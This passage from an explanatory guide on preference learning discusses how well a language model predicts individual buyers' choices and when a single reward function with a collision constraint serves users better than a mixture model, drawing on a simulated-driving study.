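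Even a more capable model can't tell from a video which of two housemates wants the banana on the top shelf without evidence about the person. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini some of a buyer's choices between product descriptions and asked it to predict the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, which the paper describes as too low to replace human evaluation. GPT-4o mini is an old model, but a better one would still need the buyer's own choices to learn from.

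A designer can reasonably use machine labels to teach the task and screen out clumsy behaviour, after checking a sample against people's answers on the same task. She should get the labels for personal preferences from the users themselves.

### When one reward function is the better choice

The single reward function should be the default, because it needs fewer answers and leaves fewer policies to check. It is the better choice when most of the following hold:

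- It predicts the answers of new people in new situations about as well as the richer model does when both have had the same number of answers.
- Users want much the same thing, or the designer already knows what their preferences depend on and can build it into a feature.
- Nobody needs to change the balance between criteria after training.
- Each user will answer only a handful of questions, and there is no data from other users to fill the gaps.
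- People can't tell the two robots apart in a blind comparison, or don't care about the difference.

A few unusual users don't always justify a richer model. When Bıyık had people teach a simulated car, most of their reward functions were very close to each other, and 70 questions were enough for safe and sensible driving. Of the two people who differed, one preferred hitting another car to leaving the road, and the other accepted some collisions to keep up speed, regarding them as near misses. A mixture model could have given each of them a car that drove that way, but one reward function with a constraint against collisions would serve them and everyone else on the road better.
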